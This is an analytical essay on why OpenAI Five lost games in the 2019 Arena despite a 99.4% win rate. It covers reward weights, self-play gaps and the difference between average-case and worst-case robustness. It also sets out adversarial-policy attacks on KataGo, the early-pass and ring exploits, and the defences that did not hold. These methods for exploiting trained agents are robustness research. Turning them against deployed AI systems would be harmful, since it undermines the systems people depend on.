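Every human win that OpenAI counted took at least 26 minutes, while Five often won in about 20. In Vancouver and in the ten-win streak, the humans also gained gold or buildings while Five's heroes were elsewhere, so Five's strength in fights mattered less.

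paiN and the Chinese players won with plans that would also have worked against a good human team. Six weeks later a larger and better-trained Five won with the same line-ups against Team Lithium, so those two defeats don't point to a lasting weakness that anyone could use.

The team that won ten games in a row, however, probably had a better than 74 percent chance of winning each game, since a team with a 74 percent chance would win ten in a row only about one time in 20. OG, the world champions, had just lost twice to nearly the same version of Five, so the ten-win team is much more likely to have found a specific weakness than to have been that much better than OG.

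### Scripted components

In a tweet quoted by ONE Esports, Brockman called the scripts "just a handicap", which training would not change, and distinguished them from invisibility, which Five could still learn to handle. In practice the two problems overlap, because Five could use dust on an invisible enemy only if a script had bought it.

Berner and colleagues don't list which consumables the script stopped buying after a certain point in the game. If these included dust and teleport scrolls, Five would have had fewer ways to find invisible heroes or return home late in the game, when the ten-win team was attacking its base.

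Even the script for wards depended partly on the network, which predicted how each hero would rank in wealth within the team at the end of the game. The script used this prediction to decide who should buy wards, a job human teams usually leave to their poorest heroes. A bad prediction could therefore give the job to the wrong hero.

Human teams change what they buy when they face an invisible hero or a split-pusher, while Five mostly followed item lists written in advance. FakePsyho wrote in nadipity's thread that experiments with learned item choices had looked promising, but the team ran out of time to use them. Berner and colleagues also found that, if given control of a new action, the network might quickly learn never to use it, and so never discover the few situations where it helps.

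Scripts probably made invisibility harder for Five to handle, but they are a poor explanation for its trouble with split-pushing. The network itself controlled where the heroes walked, what they attacked and when they teleported, so it could have left one hero behind to defend without any change to the scripts.

### Missing observations

Players in the Arena heard that Five could not see where Sniper's Shrapnel or Earthshaker's Fissure lay. However, the list of inputs that Berner and colleagues published includes an 8-by-8 grid of area spells around each hero, so the final version had some information about spells like Shrapnel. The list also includes a 14-by-14 grid showing which nearby ground a hero can walk on. This grid may have given Five some information about Fissure, but the list doesn't show whether it changed when the spell raised a wall.

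OpenAI Five still walked into Shrapnel and undervalued Earthshaker, whatever information its networks received. Mistakes like these could get a hero killed or lose a fight, but they are unlikely to have caused its ten losses to a team that avoided fights.

Five had most of the information it needed to notice a split-push. It received the recent health of its own buildings, the time since it had last seen each enemy hero, and the number of visible enemy creeps in each square of a 10-by-10 map. The detailed creep data covered at most 30 creeps per side and dropped those farthest from Five's heroes first, so it could leave out creeps in a lane where Five had no heroes. The 10-by-10 map still counted those creeps if they were visible.

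The list has no separate entry for backdoor protection. It may have appeared among the "modifiers" (temporary effects on a unit) that OpenAI added for creeps and buildings in December 2018. Even without that entry, Five could observe a tower regaining health while Five's heroes attacked it. It had enough data to learn that attacking without creeps was slow, although it had to infer the reason.

### What the rewards encouraged

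OpenAI wrote the reward function at the start of the project and changed it only slightly afterwards. These are the main weights that Berner and colleagues give:

| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Destroying a tower, first to fourth tier | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Every hero |
| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Every hero |
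| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

OpenAI gave kills a negative weight because a kill also brings gold and experience, and it thought the total reward would otherwise be too high. Subtracting the other team's average reward made the rewards zero-sum, so when the humans destroyed a second-tier tower, each of Five's heroes lost 3 points.

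These weights rewarded towers more than kills. Suppose a kill brings 300 gold and 300 experience. The killer earns $1.8 + 0.6 - 0.6 = 1.8$ points, or 0.36 for each hero when all five share them equally. The enemy's penalty for dying adds 0.2, for a total of 0.56. A second-tier tower is worth more than five times as much. The direct rewards therefore don't obviously explain any tendency Five had to chase heroes when it should have attacked buildings.

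The rewards also shrank as the game went on. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{t/10}$$

where $t$ is the time in minutes since the game began. Heroes become much stronger during a game and earn far more gold and experience, so without this correction training would have concentrated on the late game. The correction makes 100 gold at 5 minutes worth about 3.6 times as much as 100 gold at 30 minutes. That may have encouraged Five's early aggression, but heroes also earn gold faster later on, so it is hard to tell how much.

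### How far into the future the rewards reached

In June 2018, OpenAI raised $\gamma$, the factor that discounts future rewards, from 0.998 to 0.9997. With $T = 0.133$ seconds between decisions, Five's horizon became

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.133}{0.0003} \approx 444 \text{ seconds}$$

or a little over seven minutes. (The exact value of $T$ is four thirtieths of a second.) A horizon is longer than a half-life, the time in which a reward loses half its value. Multiplying 444 seconds by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, gives the half-life of roughly five minutes that OpenAI reported.

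The final horizon was 840 seconds, or 14 minutes, which corresponds to a half-life of about 9.7 minutes. In August 2018 OpenAI gave 14 minutes as the half-life, so it may have confused horizon with half-life.

With these numbers we can estimate how the rewards affected Five's choices around Roshan. Suppose that 30 minutes into a game Five can gain the Aegis but would lose a second-tier tower. The time correction is $0.6^3 = 0.216$, so each hero gains 1.08 points for the Aegis and loses 0.65 for the tower, a net gain of 0.43.

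Now suppose the game ends ten minutes later. Winning is worth 10 points more than losing, because the winners gain 5 and the losers lose 5. Discounted over ten minutes with the 840-second horizon, that difference is about 4.9 points. If nothing else changes, the trade raises Five's expected reward whenever it lowers Five's chance of winning by less than about 9 percentage points. The rewards could therefore have led Five into some bad trades for Roshan, as happened against paiN, though a disastrous trade would still have lowered its expected reward.

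Berner and colleagues accidentally found another mismatch between reward and winning. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member set 128 learned parameters to zero, and the altered version won about 55 percent of its games against the original. They believe training had never found this improvement because it left the shaped reward about the same.

But neither the rewards nor the horizon explains the split-pushing losses well. Five lost points as soon as it lost a tower, and a team can take a tower without losing one of its own in less than half a minute. Even the Chinese team's slow plan reduced Five's reward early, because each of Five's heroes lost 1.2 points, before the time correction, for every 1,000 gold the team's players gathered. The rewards therefore favored stopping these strategies, but Five apparently had not learned how.

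OpenAI also ran a small-scale training experiment with rewards only for winning and losing and a horizon of about an hour. The network learned far more slowly, but it came to beat a hand-written bot consistently. The researchers who watched its games thought it played the opening worse but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. So a network can learn to fight as a group without rewards for kills, gold or towers, at least when it trains by playing against itself.

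### How far ahead Five planned

A long horizon lets a system learn from distant rewards, but it doesn't show that the system plans far ahead. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, point out that such planning is hard to assess because the system has no explicit hierarchy to examine.

OpenAI's team tried to find the plans in the network's memory by adding small networks that read it and predicted whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. Raiman's estimate that Five committed to targets 60 to 90 seconds ahead came from such predictions.

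Berner and colleagues describe an attack from the first OG game that shows how these commitments could change. As Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower, the predicted probability that they would help destroy it rose. The probability fell to zero after OG's heroes chased them away. Five's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later.

In the other, all of Five's heroes attacked a second-tier tower in the middle lane. A few of OG's heroes came to save it just before it fell, and most of Five's heroes left the tower and chased them a fair distance. This resembles the chase after Lich in Vancouver. It did little harm against OG, but the same habit would hurt Five against a team that wanted to draw it away from its target.

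The predictions covered attacks on enemy buildings, not the defence of Five's own. They are good evidence that Five could keep the same target for more than a minute, but very little evidence of whether it expected an attack in a lane it had left.

### What self-play left out

Five may have struggled against split-pushing because it had rarely faced a team that played that way. The way OpenAI trained Five makes this plausible, but it is an inference, since OpenAI published no count of how often versions of Five split-pushed against each other.

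Suppose both teams in a training game usually move as groups of five, and one starts sending a hero alone to another lane. At first the hero stays too long and dies, and his four teammates lose a fight against five. For the tactic to work, he has to learn when to leave, and the other four have to learn how to avoid a fight. Training is likely to discourage the tactic before all five learn their parts. If it never becomes strong, the other team has no reason to learn to stop it.

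OpenAI had already seen a milder form of this problem when the heroes in early versions stayed together in one lane and gave up the gold in the others. The rule that assigned heroes to lanes subtracted 0.15 points for each second a hero spent in the wrong lane. According to OpenAI, the penalty ended at a random time in each game. The penalty kept heroes apart for a while, but it did not reward them for attacking buildings and avoiding fights.

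In nadipity's thread, a player called surrealmemoir asked whether training by small adjustments could move Five from group attacks to split-pushing at all. suchenzang answered that nobody could say how far apart the two strategies were inside the network, so the change might not need a large jump. FakePsyho gave some support to her view, saying he had been surprised that Five learned fairly easily to move heroes between lanes early in a game, even though this lowers its reward at first.

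Playing against older versions of itself could preserve strategies that Five had already discovered, but it was a slow way to recover one that Five had forgotten. OpenAI added a copy of the network to the pool of past opponents every ten rounds of training, which comes to about 22,000 copies by April 2019 if the team kept them all. Five played roughly 580,000 games a day against old copies, based on OpenAI's average of 250 years of play a day and assuming 45-minute games.

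Under the scoring rule, a copy that lost every game would take about four days to become roughly a third as likely to be chosen as a copy that never lost. An old copy that could suddenly beat Five again would regain its chance of being chosen just as slowly, because a win didn't raise its score and its chance rose only as the other copies' scores fell.

Random line-ups and altered starting conditions, including armour and healing, made Five's training games more varied. But a version of Five still controlled both teams, so a Riki made faster in training would still have played the way Five plays Riki.

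The random items had a similar limit. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that a team with randomly chosen items probably played worse than one with the standard set. Five may have faced heroes carrying items for destroying buildings, but unlike the ten-win team, those heroes had not bought them as part of a plan to avoid fights.

Later experiments with other systems show that self-play can help or harm depending on the game. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested TactiCrafter, a team of agents based on language models, in two competitive Minecraft games. In one, where the opponent's strategy made little difference, TactiCrafter's average result against the built-in opponents improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind after 15 rounds of self-play. In the other, where the opponent's strategy mattered a lot, its average result fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind after 20 rounds, because it had specialised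 in playing against itself.

Each test had only three repetitions, and TactiCrafter learned differently from Five. Still, the contrast fits Five's record fairly well. Better aim and timing help against almost anyone, but whether a habit of grouping together helps depends on what the opponent does.

More games against old versions would not necessarily have helped. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training methods in a card game. In three comparisons using the same learning algorithm as OpenAI, a player trained against its current self came out 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points ahead of one trained against earlier copies. The earlier copies offered more variety but did less to exploit the player's current mistakes. OpenAI's mix of 80 percent current and 20 percent past opponents was therefore a reasonable way to make Five strong, though it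 included no specific search for an opponent that could beat Five.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind tried to find such opponents while training AlphaStar for StarCraft II. Instead of relying on one network and its past versions, it trained a league of agents with different jobs. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes them:

- Main agents played themselves and every other agent in the league. They were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong.
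- Main exploiters played only the main agents, including older versions, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters played everyone, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

An exploiter only had to find one odd strategy that beat the main agent, even if it didn't play well in general. Once it did, a copy of it joined the pool of opponents, and the main agent had to learn to counter that strategy. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to a network trained on human games so that they would search in new directions.

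The league also chose past opponents differently from OpenAI. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives one version of the rule, in which an opponent's chance of selection is proportional to

$$(1-x)^p$$

where $x$ is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and $p$ controls how strongly the rule favours difficult ones. With $p = 2$, an opponent that the agent beats half the time is 25 times as likely to appear as one it beats 90 percent of the time. A strategy that starts to work again therefore returns as soon as the estimate of $x$ changes, without the long wait in OpenAI's system.

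A main exploiter trained against Five might have discovered split-pushing, because it would have been rewarded for any strategy that beat Five, even one that lost to everyone else. But training one for Dota 2 would have taken a lot of compute. AlphaStar's exploiters started from human play, while Five had no human games to learn from. An exploiter that started from random parameters would first have had to learn the game, and even Rerun, which used the final settings throughout, took about two months to reach Five's level. Starting from a copy of Five would have required much less training, but the copy would have begun with the same tendency to fight in groups.

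Berner and colleagues mention the league as a difference between the two projects but don't report testing one in Dota 2. A league is therefore a plausible remedy that OpenAI did not try, and it might not have worked.

### Whether more training would have helped

On the last day of the Arena, Brockman responded to people who said Five's losses showed it could not adapt. In a tweet reprinted by Packt Hub, he recalled that critics had said in 2018 that Five could not do strategy, and wrote, "So we trained for longer." He suggested that more training might address the new criticism too.

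He had a good precedent, since Five won long games against professionals after the defeats in Vancouver. But more self-play helps most with situations that self-play produces. It would probably have improved Five's use of rare items such as the Refresher Shard, which appeared occasionally in training. It would have helped against split-pushing only if some version of Five had begun to split-push well enough to win.

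Research on smaller games also gives some reason to doubt that more training would have fixed Five's weaknesses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained agents by self-play in several simple games, including versions of poker, and then let an adversary remove some of their available actions. The agents did not recover with more training. This is a harsher test than an unusual opponent, because practice can't restore a forbidden move, whereas Five could have learned to keep a hero back to defend its base. The games were also small, with only 5,531 states in the largest version of poker.

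Rerun had become stronger than Five and would have been the obvious system for testing Brockman's idea. Berner and colleagues expected it to keep improving, but it too had learned only from self-play. They report no games between Rerun and human teams, so we don't know whether the ten-win team could have beaten it in the same way.

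## What a 99.4 percent win rate says about robustness

The Arena was the only large test of Five against people, and most accounts reduce it to one number. OpenAI's closing tweet, which Engadget reprinted, gave 7,215 wins and 42 losses in competitive games:

$$\frac{7215}{7215+42} \approx 0.994$$

The 99.4 percent win rate is calculated correctly, but it includes 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game. Berner and colleagues explain that people often left when they were losing, and some left right after a bad draft, before play began. Five never abandoned a game, so OpenAI counted all of these as wins, including a small number that probably ended for technical or personal reasons.

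If we leave out the abandoned games, Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent. That figure slightly understates Five's performance, because most people who quit were losing. If they would have won as often as the people who finished their games, there would have been about 32 more human wins, and Five's rate over all 7,257 games would also be 99.0 percent. The true rate therefore lies between 99.0 and 99.4 percent, so the abandoned games hardly change the result, even though they make up 43 percent of the total.

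### Games, teams and players

Several accounts report the percentage of games Five won as a percentage of players it beat. Berner and colleagues themselves write in one place that Five defeated 99.4 percent of human players. The GamesBeat headline has "99.4% of players", and Engadget has 99.4 percent of "all challengers".

Five's 99.4 percent win rate is a share of games, which can differ from the share of teams that never beat it because people could play as often as they liked. The 7,257 games involved 3,193 teams, an average of 2.3 games each. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, so 99.1 percent never beat Five. GamesBeat counts 115 individual winners and WIN.gg counts 15,019 people in competitive mode, so 0.8 percent of individual players won. OpenAI's larger totals of 30,937 and 39,356 players include people who only played alongside Five.

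The number of winning teams is a little uncertain. *Feeble humans prove no match for OpenAI’s Dota 2 gods* gives 22 instead of 29, with the same totals for games and losses. The lower number fits one reading of the winning streaks that GamesBeat reported. If four teams won two in a row, three others won three and another won ten, those eight teams won 27 games. The remaining 15 wins would belong to at most 15 other teams, making no more than 23 winning teams in total. If one of those other teams won twice, but not in a row, the total would be 22.

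If GamesBeat's groups overlap instead, four teams had winning streaks of ten, three, three and two games, for a total of 18 wins. At most 24 other teams could share the remaining 24 wins, so at most 28 teams beat Five. The streaks therefore don't quite fit 29 winning teams on either reading. Berner and colleagues had OpenAI's own records and more time to check them, so 29 is the safer number. On either count, fewer than one team in 100 beat Five.

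### What the average hides

Average-case robustness is how well a system does against the opponents it happens to meet. Worst-case robustness is how well it does against the opponent best able to find and use its weaknesses. Suppose that opponent $i$ plays $n_i$ games and that Five has a chance $w_i$ of winning each one. Then

$$\text{average case} = \frac{\sum_i n_i w_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_i w_i$$

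The win rate depends on who plays and how often. The team that won ten in a row by split-pushing accounts for only ten of the 7,257 games. Without those ten, Five's win rate would have been 99.56 percent instead of 99.42. If the same team had played another 1,000 games and won 74 percent of them, Five's overall rate would have dropped to about 90.5 percent, even though Five would have been the same.

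More games against the same public would have made the 99.4 percent estimate more precise, but they would have provided little more evidence about OpenAI Five's worst-case performance unless they included players better at exploiting its weaknesses.

Luck can't explain the ten wins. If every team had the average chance of 0.58 percent in each game, the probability of winning ten particular games in a row would be

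$$0.0058^{10} \approx 4 \times 10^{-23}$$

Even with 7,257 games in which such a streak could have started, the chance remains below one in a million billion. If all teams had been equally likely to win and had played equally often, there would have been only about a 15 percent chance that any team won twice, but 13 of the 42 wins went to teams that had already won.

The 74 percent in the example is the chance per game at which a team would win ten in a row only one time in 20:

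$$0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.74$$

This is a fair bound for a team chosen in advance. But this team stands out only because of its streak, and when many teams try, the luckiest one will look better than it is. A rough correction is to assume that all 29 winning teams were equally good and that each made one attempt at ten games, which lowers the bound to 53 percent. Assuming that all 3,193 teams were equally good lowers it to 33 percent, but this greatly overstates the role of luck, because almost none of them won even once. Even so, 33 percent is 57 times the average chance of winning.

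Five's chance of winning against this one team was therefore probably below 26 percent and almost certainly below 67 percent, which can't be inferred from its average win rate of 99.4 percent.

GamesBeat also reported that teams with at least one win won 24 percent of their games. This figure makes those teams look better than they were, because the group includes only teams that won. Forty-two wins at 24 percent implies about 175 games. Since each of the 29 teams had to win at least once to be counted, the group's win rate could not have been lower than 29 in 175, or about 17 percent.

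The teams that beat OpenAI Five played 175 games in total, about six each, compared with 2.3 for the average team. Either practice helped them win, or winning made them want to keep playing. Playing more also gave them more chances to get lucky.

### How the loss rate changed over the weekend

If people were learning to beat Five, human wins should have become more common. Press reports published during the event allow a rough comparison. The table leaves out the disputed seven-minute win included in Vice's count of 1,923 wins and nine losses. It also assumes that the three teams WIN.gg counted in the first 1,000 games had won once each.

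| Games | Human wins | Share won by humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 3 | 0.30% |
| 1,001 to 1,931 | 5 | 0.54% |
| 1,932 to 7,257 | 34 | 0.64% |
| 1,932 to 7,257, without the ten-win team | 24 | 0.45% |

The rate of human wins rises, but the numbers are small. At a constant rate, one would expect about 11 human wins by the time of Vice's count, and the actual count of eight is well within the range of chance. Most of the later increase also comes from a single team.

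Vice's count may also slightly understate human wins. Vice reported 1,602 games still in progress, though these may include cooperative ones. Games in which a team quit after the draft ended in minutes, while human wins took at least 26 minutes and often much longer. The finished games at any given moment would therefore include too many quick losses and too few human wins.

The public as a whole barely improved, but one group learned to beat OpenAI Five almost every time. OpenAI could not have detected this from the overall loss rate.

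### OpenAI's case

Before the event, OpenAI asked how far Five is "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". This question about the worst case is more ambitious than asking how often Five would win. During the weekend, Brockman described it to Vice as two questions: whether top teams could learn to win consistently, and whether exploits would let even low-ranked teams win.

The answer to the second question was encouraging, because nobody found tricks against Five comparable to those found against the one-against-one bot in 2017. Visitors to The International had discovered several of those in little more than 1,000 games. Five played about seven times as many, against people who shared its weaknesses online. The people who beat Five were very good, with an average rating of 6,500 MMR. GamesBeat reports that 63 percent of them held the rank of Immortal, the highest in the game.

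Those ratings would be more informative if we also had the losers' ratings. In nadipity's Reddit thread, which gwern archived, a player asked whether OpenAI had data on teams' ratings and win rates. FakePsyho replied that OpenAI could see only what was public. If most of the 15,019 competitive players were also experts, the winners' average would be weaker evidence that beating Five took skill. It seems unlikely that most were experts, since the event was free and public, but nobody published the comparison.

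Before the Arena opened, gwern had proposed a similar test in the thread about the OG match. He wrote that if the whole Dota community coordinated its attempts and still couldn't drag Five into long games or trick it, one could safely conclude that Five was very good. By that standard the result is mixed, because most of the community failed but one team succeeded.

Brockman told GamesBeat that the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems "robust and hard to subvert". This goes well beyond the evidence. The Arena supports the narrower claim that Five had no weakness so simple that a casual team was likely to find and use it in a weekend. By then, the same opponents had also beaten Five ten games in a row, which answered Brockman's first question, about consistent wins, and showed that Five was not hard to beat for people who knew how.

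### What four days could test

The narrower claim is weaker for exploits that fewer teams could find. If one team in 1,000 could find an easy exploit during the weekend, the chance that none of 3,193 teams would find it is about 4 percent, so the Arena is good evidence against exploits of that kind. If only one team in 10,000 could find it, that chance rises to 73 percent, and the Arena provides almost no evidence. Yet such an exploit could do great damage to a system that stayed online, because the first team to find it could tell everyone else.

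Few people had time to search thoroughly for ways to beat OpenAI Five. The Arena was open for 78 hours, and GamesBeat reports that the average player spent two and a half hours in it. Irpan reports that OG's N0tail thought his team would need about 50 games to win very reliably. At 45 minutes each, those games would take more than 37 hours, while the longest anyone played in the Arena was nearly 30 hours.

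All the human play that weekend, including cooperative games, came to 10.7 years, which GamesBeat says Five generated in about 12 minutes of training. The players' search for ways to beat Five was therefore very small compared with the search that produced it, although people learn far more from each game than Five did.

The restrictions on heroes and items also gave players fewer ways to attack Five. The results might therefore make it look more robust than it would have been in the full game, where it would have faced many more unfamiliar situations.

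Finally, every attacker was human, and nobody trained a program solely to beat Five. OpenAI was in a good position to do so because it had the network and could run as many copies as it could pay for. A developer said in nadipity's thread that 32 processor cores were enough to run one game with Five. The public could play against Five but couldn't run it on their own machines.

### Why Rerun's 98 percent is a different kind of result

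Rerun, the network that OpenAI trained from scratch after the Arena, won more than 98 percent of its games against the final Five with roughly a fifth of the computation. On those numbers alone, it looks like a highly effective attack that takes relatively little computation.

Rerun learned by playing against itself, not by training to beat Five, and OpenAI stopped the training once it had shown that the new code could match and exceed Five's skill. The simplest explanation for Rerun's wins is that it was better at Dota 2. Greater skill is also a better explanation than an exploit for the 99.9 percent win rate that the version of Five that beat OG had against the 2018 version.

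Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give a test for telling an exploit from better play. They would hesitate to call it an attack if a more efficient training method produced a stronger player at a fraction of the original cost. To show an exploit, they look for a circle of results, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the attacker beats the system, the system beats some third player, and that third player beats the attacker. An attacker that was simply better than the system wouldn't lose to the third player.

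Rerun would count as an exploit under this test only if it lost to someone Five could beat, and Berner and colleagues report no such games. The ten-win team is more likely to qualify. It beat Five, which beat OG, so it would pass the test if OG would have beaten it in an ordinary match. OG probably would have, since it was a world champion team, but nobody has identified the ten-win team, and it could have included professionals.

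TrueSkill, the rating system OpenAI used to track Five's progress, could not have revealed such a circle. It gives each player a single number, and no set of single numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The difference between two players' numbers predicts who will win. Berner and colleagues write that a difference of about 8.3 corresponds to an 80 percent win rate. On TrueSkill's bell curve, a 98 percent win rate corresponds to a difference of about 20. A system's rating can rise steadily for months while the system remains weak against one unusual style.

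Rerun is literally evidence about Five's worst case, since Five had less than a 2 percent chance of beating it. But any imperfect player has a superior somewhere, so this is no surprise. The least skill or computation an opponent needs to win would be more informative. Nobody measured this for Five, but two groups of researchers later measured it for the best public Go program.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

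In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player who completely surrounds a group of the opponent's stones removes it from the board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the program that Wang and colleagues attacked, learned by self-play, as Five did. Unlike Five, it also searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

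In April 2019, many people thought that programs like Five had no serious weaknesses. A commenter called sorrge wrote in gwern's thread about the OG match that finding flaws in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had proved impossible. He thought this was probably because AlphaGo used search, and he was less sure about Five, which didn't.

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent by a method they call victim-play. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones with more search as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so training did not push it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It had access to that network's output for any position, but not to its weights.

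The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as if that territory were safe. It then lost on points under the rules it had trained on. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

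The researchers blocked the trick with a rule against passing early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 percent until just before the capture, often until one move before.

This attack won 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware, the attack still won 72 percent of 50 games. More search helped KataGo, but much less than sorrge had supposed.

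Yet the attacker was terrible at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily. Wang and colleagues were looking for this kind of circle, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same trick without a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and he also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

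Go players had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. This is the best reason to be cautious about the Arena results. If years of public use didn't reveal a trick that an expert can learn from game records, four days without an easy exploit are weak evidence that none existed. The comparison isn't perfect, since most KataGo users wanted a good opponent or good advice, while people came to the Arena to beat Five. But challengers did find a repeatable way to beat Five, without the help of a program trained to attack it.

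### Attempts to repair the weakness

The obvious response to a known exploit is to train the system against it. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions that contained the ring. The original attack soon stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training also protected KataGo against new attackers.

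A further-trained version of the ring attack still won 65 percent of games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023. The researchers also found a different attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and the rules then prevented it from taking the stone it needed in return. The developers added both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. A version of the ring attack with a larger ring then won 56 percent of games against the network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

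Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough defence. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Afterwards, KataGo almost always beat the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, also learned its own form of the ring attack. The researchers also changed the type of neural network KataGo used, and ring attacks beat that version too.

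These are some of the results from both papers, with the cost of each attack as a share of the computation that went into the version of KataGo it faced:

| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Early pass | No search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| December 2023, trained against the ring | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
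| After nine rounds of defence | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |

The defences had some effect. The new ring attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more, and Wang and colleagues had already found that attacks on defended versions took more computation for each gain in win rate. They thought that much more of this training might eventually make KataGo take too much computation to exploit. But KataGo kept learning the particular attacks it had seen rather than the general idea of protecting a ring, which a human beginner can learn in a single lesson.

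This also limits what OpenAI could have gained by training Five against the ten-win team's games. It might have stopped that team's version of split-pushing but left Five open to a slightly different one. Dota 2 is very different from Go, so the Go results can't show that this would have happened, but they make it unwise to assume that one fix would have been enough.

### What such a test would have meant for Five

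The Go results also give a rough idea of how much compute an attack on Five would have needed. Fourteen percent of Five's 770 petaflop/s-days is about 108, less than the 150 that OpenAI used for Rerun a few weeks after the Arena. An attack that needed as small a share as the early pass would have taken only one petaflop/s-day. The proportions may be quite different in Dota 2, where an attacker has to control five heroes for most of an hour and can't see the whole map. Still, OpenAI probably had enough compute for a serious attempt.

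Tseng and colleagues propose three measures that would have described Five's robustness more fully than a win rate. One is whether an opponent can make a system commit losing blunders that a person would avoid. Five probably did poorly on this measure, since good human teams know how to answer split-pushing. Another is how much computation it takes to train an attacker that wins. Nobody tried to train one against Five, so its result on that measure is unknown.

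The third is whether a system can overcome its weaknesses by using more computation per decision. KataGo could do this to some extent by searching more. Five could not, because it made each decision in a fraction of a second with a single pass through its network. It used the same amount of computation whether it was defending its Ancient or walking to the shop.
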